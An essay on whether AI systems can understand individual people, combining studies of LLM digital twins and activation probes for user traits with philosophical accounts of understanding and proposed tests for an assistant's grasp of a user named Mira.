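They could also estimate how much of the variance in d a perfect predictor would explain, because the *Twin-2K-500* participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61 per cent of the variance was stable, and the rest was noise that no predictor could be expected to explain. Only about a tenth of the stable part came from people's general tendency to answer high or low. Nearly all of the stable part was specific to particular questions, such as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. The LLM recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while a person's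 own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent.

The LLM did far better on questions about which policies people supported than on the other questions. So it might predict Mira's views on taxes well but fail to predict what she would think of ranking her colleagues for dismissal.

Some of the missing information may already have been in the data. *Twin-2K-500* gave the LLM everything a participant had said. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a method that learns which of those answers matter for a given prediction. With the small LLM GPT-5.4 nano, replacing the full transcript with this selection raised exact matches from 57.3 to 62.3 per cent for one set of answers and from 55.8 to 62.6 per cent for the other. A long record of someone isn't much use to a system that can't pick out the relevant parts, and that probably applies to memory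 features too.

### Why the headline figures differ

Much of the difference between an accuracy of 85 per cent and a correlation of 0.2 comes from how researchers score the systems rather than from the technology.

| Data and measure | Typical answer | LLM with personal data | Person's own second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, exact matches (Park and colleagues, 2026 revision) | 59.3 | 72.8 | 79.5 |
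| *Twin-2K-500*, partial credit (as rescored by Ahn and colleagues) | 75.6 | 72.7 | 81.6 |
| The 19 later studies, partial credit (as rescored by Ahn and colleagues) | 76.9 | 75.8 | not measured |

The LLM does clearly better than the typical answer in the first row but worse in the second. Dividing by the last column would hide this difference, because the two rows would come out similar, at about 0.92 and 0.89.

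Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across participants for each question, whereas they report that Park's team calculated them across questions for each participant. A system can get a high correlation across questions just by knowing that most people rate honesty above tax increases, but that knowledge won't give it a high correlation across participants.

The rest of the difference seems to be real. The General Social Survey asks about work, religion and politics, and people had talked about many of the same things in their interviews. The 19 later studies often asked about things that had little to do with the participants' earlier answers. The interview format is a less likely explanation, because in the 2026 revision interviews and survey answers did equally well on the General Social Survey. A stronger LLM may make better use of personal data, but even Claude Opus 5.5 barely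 beat the typical answer when it had only demographics.

The best current evidence shows that an LLM can capture a good deal about an individual when it has rich material on subjects related to the question, but not that it can do so for questions on other subjects.

### Reading a user's age from activations

All these studies judge a system by its answers. Researchers have also looked inside LLMs with probes, small classifiers that predict a trait from activations, the numbers an LLM computes at each layer. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation at one layer by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts a trait such as "adult" if the total is high enough. Researchers set the weights using conversations in which they know the user's age, then test the probe on new conversations.

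Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used thousands of synthetic conversations to train linear probes on Llama 2 Chat, an early open LLM from Meta. The probes predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status correctly 94 to 98 per cent of the time.

This seemed to show that the LLM had formed a picture of its user. But in *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier only on short sequences of characters and words from the conversations, without the LLM's activations, and it was right 92 to 98 per cent of the time. The conversations had been written to reveal the trait, so anyone could identify it from the text. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy neither establishes nor rules out that the LLM represents its users' traits. He proposes measuring how much of the gap a probe closes between what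 simple features of the text predict and the most that the full input could predict. This is the same formula as in the engineers example, with the prediction from simple text features replacing the base rate.

People's traits are harder to infer from real conversations than from synthetic ones. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6, a large recent LLM, guessed people's gender and English proficiency from their conversations better than it would have by always naming the most common group, but not their age, education or marital status. For education it scored 33 out of 100, while always naming the most common group would have scored about 60. Linear probes on two other LLMs, Gemma and Llama, mostly beat that baseline in some of the later layers. So activations can contain some information about real users, though much less obviously than the synthetic conversations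 suggested.

Even a very accurate probe wouldn't show that the LLM uses the trait. Mira's spelling might show that she went to school in Britain, and a probe could detect this, but the LLM might give her the same answer about the strength of a bolt wherever she had gone to school. A sufficiently flexible probe can also infer the trait by combining clues that the LLM never combined. So researchers still have to alter the activations, for example by shifting them in the direction the probe associates with the trait.

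Even if the reply then changes, the user model they have found may represent only a type of person. "Adult, female, college-educated, middle income" describes millions of people besides Mira. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), another study of probes, looked at how stereotypes affect an LLM's guesses about its users, using cues such as beer for men and trips to the mall for adolescents. Rich's Grundy made similar inferences, such as a taste for thrills from an interest in sports.

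### Good stereotypes and bad survey answers

A stereotype that fits a person can easily be mistaken for knowledge of that person. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave several older LLMs people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. On openness to experience, which the questionnaire scores from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error was 0.50, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population's distribution. Much of that advantage didn't depend on the posts, since GPT-4's average error without them was 0.58. With the posts, its error was about 0.2 for the quarter of people who were most open and about 1.1 for the quarter who were least open. Most people in the sample were quite open, so an LLM that assumed everyone was would seem to understand most of them but would misjudge the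 rest.

Averaging over typical people will therefore overstate how well a system that models only the type can model individuals. People who depart from the type, such as the 30 engineers who accept the post, are more informative. A test could check whether Mira's assistant would have detected the difference if it had been working for one of them.

A system's failure to predict someone's survey answers doesn't necessarily mean it lacks information about that person. Toubia and colleagues asked participants how many African countries belong to the United Nations, after mentioning a high or a low number. People guessed higher after seeing the high number than after seeing the low one. Nearly 99 per cent of the digital twins, LLM simulations of the participants, gave the correct answer, 54. They failed to predict people's answers probably because the LLM could recall the correct one and used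 it, rather than because it lacked information about the participants.

Surveys also test only a small part of what we know about one another. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that Park's study compares recorded answers, and doesn't test whether people close to the participants would recognise them in conversation with the simulation, or whether the likeness would last. Even Mira's oldest friend might not know whether she would choose 5 or 6 on a scale about hiring algorithms. These studies usually judge a twin against the person's own second answer, so a correlation of 0.2 doesn't show whether the twin did worse than a friend would have. To find out, researchers would have to give friends the same questions, then ask both the friends and the twins about things friends can be expected to know.

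## Testing whether a system grasps a person's reasons

Many philosophers have held that understanding a person means seeing why an action or a feeling made sense to them. Mira keeps refusing the post because she would have to rank her friends for dismissal, which seems wrong to her. Her oldest friend could know this and still do badly on a survey about her. Someone who only predicts that she will refuse a fourth offer may know none of it.

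### Verstehen and re-enactment

This idea is often called *Verstehen*, the German word for understanding. Its best-known advocate was the philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911), who thought that history and the other human sciences differ from the natural sciences because they deal with lived experience, which includes what people feel and decide as well as what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) explains that, for Dilthey, we understand an episode in someone's life only when we see how it helps to realise their basic values. Mira's refusal would make sense as part of a life in which loyalty to friends matters more than rank or pay.

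The sociologist Max Weber tied this kind of interpretation to causal explanation. He warned that an interpretation may make excellent sense of an action and still be only a plausible hypothesis about why the person did it.

The British philosopher R. G. Collingwood (1889–1943) distinguished mapping someone's thoughts from outside, by noting how each depends on the others, from re-enacting them, by thinking them through again ourselves. On his view, a psychologist who perfectly mapped Abraham Lincoln's beliefs, hopes and fears would still not know how the world looked to Lincoln. Taking the intentional stance means predicting what a person will do from their beliefs and wants, which doesn't require re-enacting their thoughts.

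In the mid-twentieth century, critics of Verstehen objected that interpreters too easily project their own concerns onto other people. They also pointed out that people can live through events without being able to explain them, so reliving those events in imagination doesn't guarantee an explanation. An interpreter's feeling of having understood someone is therefore weak evidence, and the interpretation needs an independent check.

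### A collector of saucers of mud

In *Understanding as an Intellectual Virtue*, Grimm (2017) starts with the natural world. A child sees a helium balloon rise and works out that the helium made it rise, not its colour or the time of day. She can now answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Grimm thinks understanding nature largely consists in grasping what depends on what, in a way that lets us answer such questions.

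Grimm then imagines a traveller from another species who studies a human mind in the same way. The traveller learns how the person's beliefs, desires, loves and fears depend on one another, and so can explain why the person acts as he does. Grimm thinks the person could still complain that the traveller doesn't really understand him, because the traveller doesn't know what it is like to be human. Knowing what something is like can mean knowing how it feels, such as how vanilla ice cream tastes. It can also mean being able to take up someone's attitudes and imagine caring about things as they do, which Grimm considers more important for understanding people.

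In an earlier paper, from 2016, he wrote that to understand someone's action, we have to see their goal as good or worth choosing. *On understanding people, structure, desires, and ourselves* (Morales-Carbonell, 2021) quotes his example of a person devoted to collecting saucers of mud. We might simulate the collector's thinking and predict what he will do next, yet remain perplexed by the project. Similarly, an assistant might perfectly predict Mira's choices from a note that she avoids ranking colleagues, while treating her avoidance as just an odd habit.

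Morales-Carbonell doubts that seeing a goal as worth choosing takes a special kind of attitude. He takes "desirable" to mean that we could desire the thing ourselves, not just that somebody could, since people can desire almost anything. But we find out what we could desire in much the same ways as we find out whether Sven could desire chocolate. We look at what he has eaten before, or at what his sister eats if she is similar to him, or we imagine him with chocolate in front of him. All of these involve working out how a desire depends on someone's history and situation, which is the kind of grasp the child has of the balloon, applied to a more complicated subject.

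He allows one possible exception. When we imagine ourselves in someone's position, we may find that we actually want what they want, without having reasoned our way to it. He thinks this is valuable, but doesn't think its value shows we need it to understand others. He also warns that knowing how *we* could want something doesn't tell us how a particular person wants it. For example, a colleague might see the appeal of turning down Mira's promotion because he hates meetings, but that wouldn't bring him any closer to her reason.

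The disagreement affects what a test can show. If Morales-Carbonell is mostly right, questions about changed circumstances measure most of what matters, and an LLM could in principle answer them. If Grimm is right, a system could answer all of them and still lack the understanding that is missing in the mud example.

### Seeing a reason without agreeing with it

Grimm's 2016 requirement seems too strong in one respect. In *Being Understood*, Dishaw (2024) objects that it would prevent us from understanding anyone whose values we reject, including political opponents, though these are often the people we most need to understand. It also fails for people who don't endorse their own reasons. He describes a young scholar who has concluded that she ought to spend June with her family but can't commit to it, because she keeps thinking of the work she could get done. She doesn't believe this justifies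 her indecision, so someone who understands her needn't believe it either.

Dishaw proposes instead that we understand a person when we can see their reasons *as* justifying what they do or feel, whether or not we think those reasons actually justify it. He compares this to seeing a stick in water as bent while knowing it is straight. An older colleague who no longer cares much about professional success can remember how important it once seemed, and so can see the young scholar's reasons as she sees them. Similarly, a friend might think Mira should take the post because somebody will rank the team anyway and she would do it more fairly, but still see why ranking her friends looks wrong to her.

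Dishaw also argues that a correct explanation isn't enough for understanding a person. In Dishaw's example, Ava is leaving a good job after twenty years because it has become dull and she fears it makes no difference to the world. Her spouse tells her she is having a mid-life crisis, since people her age often report lower satisfaction and want a change. Dishaw supposes that the spouse is right, and could even say whether Ava would have quit after ten years, or if she had been single. But facts about people her age are not among Ava's reasons for leaving. She has been trying to share her reasons, and her spouse has not taken them in. The personnel analyst who explained Mira's refusal with statistics about long-serving engineers also left out Mira's own reasons.

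In another version of the story, the spouse believes everything Ava says about her reasons and replies, "Noted." Ava can't complain that her spouse believes anything false about them, yet she may feel as lonely as before. Dishaw argues that this is because she gets only her own beliefs reflected back at her. Memory features carry the same risk. If Mira tells her assistant why she refuses, it can save the sentence and repeat it in every later letter without doing more than Ava's spouse did.

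### Humane understanding

Reasons for feelings matter here as much as reasons for actions. In *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding*, Bailey (2022) calls directly apprehending how another person's emotion makes sense "humane understanding". She argues that it comes only from empathy, which she defines as emotionally charged, imaginative perspective-taking. Suppose the third offer upset Mira. Someone could infer this from her curt reply, but would gain humane understanding of her feeling only by imagining reading the offer with her friends' names in mind and feeling how upsetting that would be.

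Bailey thinks this kind of understanding matters morally as well as for what it tells us, and holds that fully virtuous relations with other people require it. That helps explain why people value being understood in this way, since it differs from having their feelings recorded accurately. Dishaw, who refers to Bailey when he describes Ava's loneliness, offers a fuller explanation. Someone who understands us forms their own representation of our reasons instead of borrowing our account of them, and also gets us right. We are then present in their thoughts as we really are, which he regards as a way of being with them.

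An AI assistant might well interpret Mira correctly. It is harder to say whether the assistant would be someone she could be with, and that question matters more to Dishaw's account of why understanding is valuable than to his account of what understanding is. His definition requires the interpreter to represent her reasons in a way that makes them appear good. He doesn't say that the representation must be conscious, although the older colleague in his example remembers feeling the force of those reasons.

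### The argument from simulation

The main argument that understanding someone's reasons requires a mind like theirs comes from simulation theory, the view that we understand others by using our own minds as models. Dinishak (2023), in *Empathy, Like-mindedness, and Autism*, sets out the version that the philosopher Karsten Stueber defends. To understand why someone did something, we imagine having their beliefs and wants, set aside any of ours that they don't share, and see what we would then think, feel and do. For example, if one traveller misses a train by a minute and another by two hours, we see at once that the first has more reason to be annoyed, because she could have caught it by walking a little faster.

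Stueber thinks simulation is the only way to grasp why a particular person's beliefs and wants gave them a reason to act on a particular occasion. Simulation works only if the two minds are sufficiently alike, since a mind that is too different is a poor model of the other. One could therefore argue that an LLM can't understand Mira, because if it has never been loyal to anyone or dreaded hurting a friend, it has nothing in itself to model her with.

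Some philosophers also think that nobody can properly grasp a concept like romantic love or chronic pain without having had the experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Stephen Turner's example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The daughter knows the word and could probably define it, but her mother thinks she would apply it unreliably.

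This last point can be partly tested. If lacking experience of love makes someone apply the concept unreliably, they should make mistakes about who is in love or what a person in love would do. If an LLM made no more of these mistakes than experienced adults, that would be evidence against the claim that reliable use needs experience, though someone could still say that the LLM lacked a full grasp of the concept.

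### People who have never been there

People often seem to understand choices they have never faced. Grimm quotes the classicist Mary Beard, who stood in the ruins of Ephesus and tried to work out how Romans who came there to buy slaves saw what they were doing. She guessed that they saw it as shopping. They may have wondered whether the seller was cheating them, or whether they would miss a better offer the following week. Beard has never bought a slave and finds the trade deplorable, but she gets to the buyers' point of view through what she knows about Rome and about shopping.

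A defender of simulation will point to the shopping. Beard hasn't shared the Romans' experience, but she has worried about getting a bad deal, and she can imagine having that worry in a very different situation. Stueber allows for this kind of adjustment. Parents trying to understand a teenager may have to set aside what seems important to adults and give much more weight to the opinions of the teenager's friends, an adjustment they can learn from psychology. So even on his view, information can replace a good deal of shared experience.

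In her paper, Dinishak asks what non-autistic people might be unable to understand about autistic people, whereas researchers have usually explained failures of understanding between the two groups by looking for something that autistic people lack. Matt, an autistic man, recalled being terrified in a drive-through car wash as a child because the brushes sounded to him like machine gunfire. He couldn't explain this at the time, so his mother would have seen only a child who was upset for no apparent reason. Non-autistic people also tend to treat hand-flapping as a meaningless symptom, though some autistic people report that it helps them tell where their bodies are in space.

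Dinishak argues that autistic people's sensory and motor differences may affect their development from infancy, and so shape almost everything about how they deal with the world. An interpreter can set aside a particular belief, such as that drinking beer is wrong, but it is much less clear that anyone can set aside their whole way of hearing, moving and paying attention. Non-autistic people may therefore be unable to simulate some autistic people's reasons. If so, and if Stueber is right that simulation is the only way to grasp a person's reasons, they can't grasp those reasons at all.

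She presents this as a real possibility and leaves open whether there are other routes. Her examples give some grounds for hope that there are. A reader who has never heard a car wash as gunfire can see why Matt was terrified as soon as he makes the comparison. The reader probably still relies on a fear of gunfire, so this doesn't refute simulation theory. But the crucial information came from Matt's description, and imagining oneself in an ordinary car wash would not have supplied it.

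An LLM has been trained on an enormous number of such descriptions. It could work out from Matt's that he would want to avoid the car wash, and that earplugs might help more than reassurance. But it may have no fear of its own for the description to draw on. Whether LLMs have feelings is disputed, and any they have may not resemble ours.

Simulation theory convincingly explains how people often come to grasp one another's reasons. It is less convincing as a limit on all possible interpreters, because it doesn't rule out that some could learn from testimony how fear or loyalty makes certain facts count as reasons. Bailey argues that humane understanding, by contrast, comes only from empathy. If she is right, a system that can't have emotionally charged imaginings can't have humane understanding, however well it explains what people feel.

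Another lesson from the autism literature is that failing to find someone's reason doesn't show that they had none. An interpreter who relies on what is typical will fail most often with people unlike the majority. A test of whether an LLM grasps reasons should therefore include people whose reasons are unusual and let them say what a good explanation would have to include.

### Changing the offer

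The offer without the ranking duty distinguished risk aversion from Mira's real reason. A test could use several such changes to find out which reason a system has identified. Suppose there are three possible explanations for Mira's refusals: she avoids risk, she wants to stay in technical work, or she thinks it wrong to rank her friends for dismissal. All three fit the record so far, but they lead to different predictions about how she will respond if the firm changes its offer.

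| Changed offer | If she avoids risk | If she wants technical work | If she objects to ranking her friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed job security, ranking duty stays | may accept | refuses | refuses |
| No ranking duty, otherwise the same | refuses | refuses | may accept |
| Mostly design work, ranking duty stays | refuses | may accept | refuses |

The researchers would ask the assistant to explain Mira's past refusals and then to predict her response to each new offer. They would compare its predictions with her answers, collected separately. Three offers are too few, because a system guessing yes or no at random would get all three right one time in eight. With ten offers, it would get them all right about one time in a thousand. The explanation also has to support the predictions. If the assistant says that Mira is loyal to her friends but predicts that she will rank them in exchange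 for job security, it either doesn't mean much by "loyal" or isn't using its own explanation.

Mira's answers about imaginary offers may not match what she would really do. Park and colleagues' interviews helped LLMs predict what people said in surveys, but did not clearly help them predict how people played games for real money. Where possible, researchers should use choices people go on to make.

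In Dishaw's story, Ava's spouse shows the limit of this method by correctly answering a wide range of what-if questions without engaging with her reasons at all. But Dishaw's examples vary only how long she has worked there, whether she is in a relationship, and the season. None of them changes what Ava objects to. It would be more telling to ask whether she would stay if the job became interesting, or if she came to believe that it did some good. An explanation based only on her age would probably get this wrong. A sufficiently detailed statistical model might get it right, which would show that it tracks her reasons, though Dishaw could still deny that it sees them as reasons.

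### Asking Mira

Because of cases like Ava's, the test needs a second part, in which researchers ask the person. In Dishaw's view, we feel understood only when someone represents us in a way we can recognise as our own. Researchers could show Mira the assistant's explanation and ask her whether the reason it gives is hers.

If Mira simply agrees with the assistant's explanation of her reasons, that is weak evidence that it understands them, since people may accept an explanation because it is kind or well written. Researchers should show her several explanations of similar length and warmth, without telling her where they came from, and ask which part of each she recognises. If she chooses the right one because it mentions what the ranking would do to her friends, that is much better evidence than if she chooses it because it calls her principled. If she has already told the assistant her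 reason, an accurate explanation may only repeat what she said, so the researchers would have to ask about situations that her own account didn't cover.

Her answer isn't final either. Rich built Grundy around the finding that people report badly on their own thinking. Critics of Verstehen from critical theory add that a person's own view of their actions can hide unacknowledged motives and the economic and social pressures on them. Mira may be partly afraid of conflict and prefer to call that loyalty. If so, the results of changing the offers will conflict with her own account, and neither is automatically right. An explanation is much less doubtful if she recognises it and it also predicts what she does.

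### Saying the reason and using it

Even a correct explanation shows only that a system can produce one when asked. Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states to others "theory of mind," and have often tested it with stories like the one about Alice and her glasses. Such a story tests whether a system can track what Alice believes, but not whether it sees why she wants her glasses or would take her belief into account if nobody asked about it.

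A better test of whether an assistant can use a person's reason would not ask about it directly. Suppose the firm invites Mira to join a "talent calibration panel" and she asks her assistant to draft an acceptance. The attached description never uses the word "ranking", but it mentions near the end that panel members will place colleagues in order before the next round of redundancies. An assistant that has only stored the sentence "Mira refuses to rank her friends" might write a cheerful acceptance, while one that can use her reason would point out what the panel does before she accepts.

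Researchers could give the same assistant the same facts twice, once asking, "Why might Mira object to this panel?" and once asking only for the letter. If it answers the question correctly but writes the letter without comment, it can state her reason but doesn't apply it. They would also need a control, such as a panel that allocates office space, because an assistant that objects to every invitation would pass the letter test without knowing anything about her. People have this gap too. For example, someone may be able to explain why a friend hates surprise parties and still help plan one.

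### A good reason that wasn't hers

Such tests are most likely to miss a mistake when the system gives a plausible reason that was not the person's own. Mira's assistant might explain that she turned down the post because she loves engineering and doesn't want to spend her days in meetings. This would make her refusal look sensible, and many engineers could truthfully say it. Mira might even leave it in the letter, because it is easier to tell the firm than her real reason.

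This explanation fails by Dishaw's standard, however attractive it is, because understanding requires getting the person right. The assistant has seen how *a* reason could justify refusing, which is roughly what Weber meant by a plausible hypothesis. Stueber describes the human form of this error as projection, in which interpreters attribute their own attitudes to someone who doesn't share them. An LLM could make a similar mistake by attributing to Mira whatever reason people most often give in her situation.

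Grimm argues that an understanding person neither condemns others too quickly nor refuses ever to find fault with them. Both faults produce false beliefs about people's motives. An assistant that always finds a creditable reason for what its user did will sometimes be right, and users will usually welcome its explanations, but neither is evidence that it has grasped why a particular user acted.

Some rival reasons are so similar that ordinary questions won't separate them. Perhaps Mira doesn't think it wrong to rank her friends, and only fears that they would resent her for it. Both explanations fit every row of the table above. To tell them apart, the firm would have to offer her the post with a guarantee that nobody would ever learn who had drawn up the list.

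## Testing whether a system takes an interest in the person

Mira's assistant can write a polite refusal that gives no reason, and it doesn't need to find out whether she thinks the ranking is wrong or only fears her friends' resentment. Her oldest friend might still want to know, and might bring it up over dinner weeks later. Some philosophers think that we can't understand people without taking this kind of interest in them, and that AI systems take no such interest.

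"Interest" can mean curiosity, concern or having a stake. Curiosity is wanting to find out about Mira, and a novelist at the next table in a café may be curious about her without caring whether she is happy. Concern is wanting things to go well for her, and an aunt may want that without ever wondering what she does all day. Someone has a stake if things can go well or badly for them depending on what happens to Mira or on whether they have understood her correctly. Her landlord has a stake in whether she keeps her job, but may be neither curious nor concerned about her.

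### Attention and letting be

The French philosopher Simone Weil (1909–1943) thought that loving other people depends on a very demanding kind of curiosity, which she called attention. In a 1942 essay on school studies, she argued that the real use of a geometry problem is to train this ability. Someone who pays attention holds back their own thoughts and waits, without straining after an answer, until they can take in what is in front of them. She illustrated this with a legend in which the Grail belongs to the first person who asks its guardian, a king almost paralysed by a wound, what he is going through. Weil's questioner doesn't know in advance what the answer will be useful for, unlike a doctor who asks where it hurts in order to choose a treatment. Iris Murdoch later borrowed the idea for her example of a woman who looks again at a daughter-in-law she has dismissed.

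In *Loving and knowing*, De Jaegher (2019) goes further and argues that knowing and loving are fundamentally the same way of relating to something. In an example she takes from the philosopher Kym Maclaren, a trainer who sees his horse only as a way to make money works it constantly and ignores its need to roam and play. The horse becomes sullen and eventually breaks down. De Jaegher argues that the trainer harmed the horse by knowing it badly, because his own purposes determined almost everything about how he saw it. She calls this overdetermining. Someone can also underdetermine what they know, by staying so detached that they never engage with it. Good knowing, which she and Maclaren call "letting be", is a continual adjustment between these two faults, and it changes both the knower and what is known.

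Describing Mira as risk-averse in the note overdetermines her in this sense, because it fits her into a category the assistant already had. Ava's spouse made something like the opposite mistake by answering "Noted" when Ava gave her reasons for leaving her job.

De Jaegher's best example concerns dementia. Psychologists have tested patients' emotional skills by asking them to sort photographs of faces into happy, sad and angry. Patients get worse at this, and researchers have concluded that they lose their emotional capacities. But people who spend time with a patient can often see which nurses she feels comfortable with and how this varies from day to day. The researchers were interested in how well patients sorted faces, so they missed an emotional ability that a patient's family could see.

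These cases show that a narrow interest can hide important facts. They are weaker evidence that love is the remedy. A greedier but cleverer trainer would have let the horse roam, because a broken horse earns nothing. De Jaegher also says that people with purely practical aims still have to avoid overdetermining what they know.

### How curiosity affects what someone finds out

Interest in a person seems to lead to understanding partly by directing attention. There are more facts about Mira than anyone could follow up, including her route to work, her punctuation and the pause before she mentions her team, and what people want from her affects which ones they notice. The program Sparck Jones imagined for a benefits office would record a disability because it changes the amount due, but it would not record the pause, which has no effect on the amount.

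Interest also affects when someone stops asking questions. Suppose Mira's assistant considers three explanations of her refusals equally likely: she avoids risk, she wants technical work, or she objects to ranking her friends. Its uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. It could ask whether she would take the post without the ranking duty. The probability that she says yes is ⅓, and that would leave only the third explanation. The probability that she says no is ⅔, and that would leave the other two explanations and 1 bit of uncertainty. The expected uncertainty after her answer is therefore ⅔ × 1 ≈ 0.67 bits, so her answer would give the assistant about 0.92 bits of information about her on average.

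For a letter that gives no reason, though, the answer would not change what the assistant writes. A system that asks only when the answer could change its present output will therefore never ask this question. A curious system would ask anyway, even if doing so took an extra turn of conversation.

Developers can build this kind of curiosity into a system by rewarding it for reducing its uncertainty. They may not need to, because an assistant with a memory feature will probably write more letters for Mira, and knowing her reason could help it later. If curiosity just means a tendency to seek more information about a person than the task needs, there is no obvious reason an AI system couldn't have it. Weil would want more than this. A system that asks Mira about everything in order to fill a profile might exhaust her, and it isn't holding back its own purposes.

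### Haugeland's frightened rat

The American philosopher John Haugeland thought that computers can't understand even ordinary language because they have no stake in anything. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University course notes, explains the argument of his 1979 paper *Understanding Natural Language*. In one of his examples, a friend had a white rat that followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. She sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled the rat out, and passers-by applauded.

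To translate this into German, a translator has to choose between words for "sheepish" that suggest being simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argued that choosing correctly requires appreciating how embarrassing the incident was, and that only a being with a sense of itself, which events can enlarge or diminish, can appreciate embarrassment. The problem, he said, is that computers "don't give a damn". He also thought that everyday talk may depend on this ability as much as literature does, so engineers couldn't leave it for later.

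Haugeland's 1979 argument was partly a prediction about what computers would be able to do. He stressed this in an interview, Eurozine's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*. He had tried to explain why early language programs failed, whereas the philosopher John Searle had argued that such programs would understand nothing even if they worked beautifully. Current LLMs routinely translate anecdotes like this one and can explain why they are funny. Either they have a sense of self, which few of Haugeland's followers would accept, or choosing the right word for "sheepish" doesn't require one. A system can apparently learn which word fits from people's descriptions of embarrassment.

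Haugeland's defenders can fall back on a position closer to Searle's. In *Haugeland's understanding*, Lemelin (2025) applies the argument to LLMs and treats care and the capacity to take responsibility as preconditions for understanding. He rejects "additive" theories, which treat caring as something added to an understanding that is already complete without it. LLMs' success at translation doesn't refute this version of the argument. But if no performance could count as evidence of understanding without care, testing for understanding requires a way to detect care that doesn't rely on performance alone.

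### Reckoning and judgement

In *Reckoning and Judgment*, Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist influenced by Haugeland, makes a different distinction, between reckoning and judgement. Reckoning is the calculating kind of rationality at which computers excel, while judgement is dispassionate thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action and suited to the situation. He thinks AI will produce reckoning systems that change the world, but that nothing in the field as currently conceived comes close to judgement.

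Smith thinks judging requires commitment to the world that one's thoughts are about. A judge has to distinguish things from representations of them, and the actual from the merely possible, and care about the difference. When Mira's assistant predicts another refusal from its note about risk, it is reckoning. If Mira isn't risk-averse, a judge who wrote that note has failed at something that mattered to him, whereas the assistant may simply have a false line of text. *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, Philosophy Now's review of Smith's book, calls this a lack of "skin in the game".

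Part of Smith's standard can be tested. An assistant that tells Mira, "I have a note that you avoid risk, but this refusal doesn't seem to fit it," is at least behaving as though it can distinguish the note from Mira herself. It is much harder to establish whether it cares about the difference. Training penalises wrong answers by changing the network, but it doesn't follow that anything is bad for the network. De Jaegher would trace caring to the need to stay alive. Sugar matters to a bacterium because it has to swim towards sugar or die, and on her view human caring is a far more complex form of this. An LLM doesn't have to keep itself alive. Its developer may replace it if it misreads its users, but whether that would be a loss for the LLM is disputed.

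People also often fall short of Smith's standard, as he concedes. A tired personnel officer who ticks "risk-averse" on Mira's form may never think about her again. We don't usually conclude that the officer can't judge, because he could have judged on another day. But it would be unfair to compare the assistant's ordinary work with the best that people can do.

### The swindler and the interrogator

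A swindler might study Mira for months. He notices that she pauses before mentioning her team, and he knows she would do almost anything for the people on it. He plans to tell her that one of them urgently needs money. A skilled interrogator might use the same knowledge to get her to inform on a colleague. Both wish her harm, but they may know her motives better than some of her friends do.

This is a serious problem for the view that understanding a person requires concern for them. One could reply that the swindler sees only the parts of Mira he can use and stops looking once he has her bank details, which is probably true of most swindlers. But concern narrows people's view too. Parents who love their children sometimes miss what they would rather not know, and a friend who wants to think well of Mira may never consider that she is partly afraid of conflict, while the swindler has to judge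 her accurately to deceive her.

De Jaegher could say that the swindler overdetermines Mira, much as the trainer did the horse, but her discussion of hatred suggests a different answer. She says that we do have to love a disease to know it well enough to eliminate it, in the sense that we have to open ourselves to it and engage with it as fully as possible. We can love something in this sense and still want to destroy it, so this love can't be the same as concern. A swindler who is attentive enough might therefore love Mira in this sense.

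The swindler is intensely curious about Mira, and he has a stake in understanding her because he loses months of work if he gets her wrong. His stake is financial, but it gives him a reason to check his picture of her against the facts. That is a large part of what Smith asks for, though the swindler lacks Smith's ethical commitment.

A different case also challenges the idea that understanding requires curiosity and stakes. A bored dinner guest who has managed engineers for thirty years hears Mira deflect a question about promotion and immediately sees what the trouble is. He is right and could explain why, but he soon forgets her. It seems odd to deny that he understood something important about her, though his lack of interest meant that he learned nothing more. Interest may therefore be mainly a cause of understanding people rather than a part of it, though understanding them in any depth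 usually requires it. Smith could answer that the guest still cares about getting people right in general, or he would never have become so good at it.

Concern still matters, because people who want to be understood usually want it from someone who cares about them. But concern seems to be separate from understanding, so an AI system that lacked it could still understand Mira. She would have good reason to be careful about what she told such a system.

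### The company's interest

Even if Mira's assistant has no interest of its own, its user model reflects the interests of the company that builds it. The company decides what the memory feature should save, which behaviour training should reward, and what counts as success. OpenAI's test with the vegetarian's meal ideas is sensible for a product, but a standard like that selects facts about people according to whether they improve later answers. The horse trainer's mistake could therefore appear in Mira's user model, because the designers would have decided in advance, for their own purposes, what was worth noticing about her.

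A company's interest in its users can resemble any of the three kinds. The company behind Mira's assistant may want to learn about her, may want her to do well, and certainly has a stake in whether she renews her subscription. When the assistant ends a reply by asking how the talk with her manager went, her answer may enable it to help her, or the question may keep her in the chat longer.

Researchers could separate some of these possibilities by giving the assistant cases in which what is good for Mira conflicts with what is good for the company. Mira might mention that she now talks to the assistant every evening instead of seeing her friends, and then ask for a plan for tonight. An assistant that suggests calling one of them is acting in her interest, even though she would use it less. But the company may have trained it to do that, out of real concern for users or to protect its reputation.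 The test would show whose good the behaviour serves, but not whether the system wants anything.

### Imagining and asking

Of the three kinds of interest, curiosity has the most visible effect, because it leads people to ask questions. There is good evidence that asking questions helps. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley first described eight tests of interpersonal understanding to 336 people, about 68 per cent of whom expected that imagining oneself in the other person's position would improve performance. In 24 experiments, Eyal and colleagues then instructed some participants to do this while they judged emotions from faces and postures, spotted lies and fake smiles, or predicted what their partners would enjoy. The instruction did not reliably make them more accurate, and on the whole made them slightly less so. It could make people rely less on their own point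 of view, but what they relied on instead was no better.

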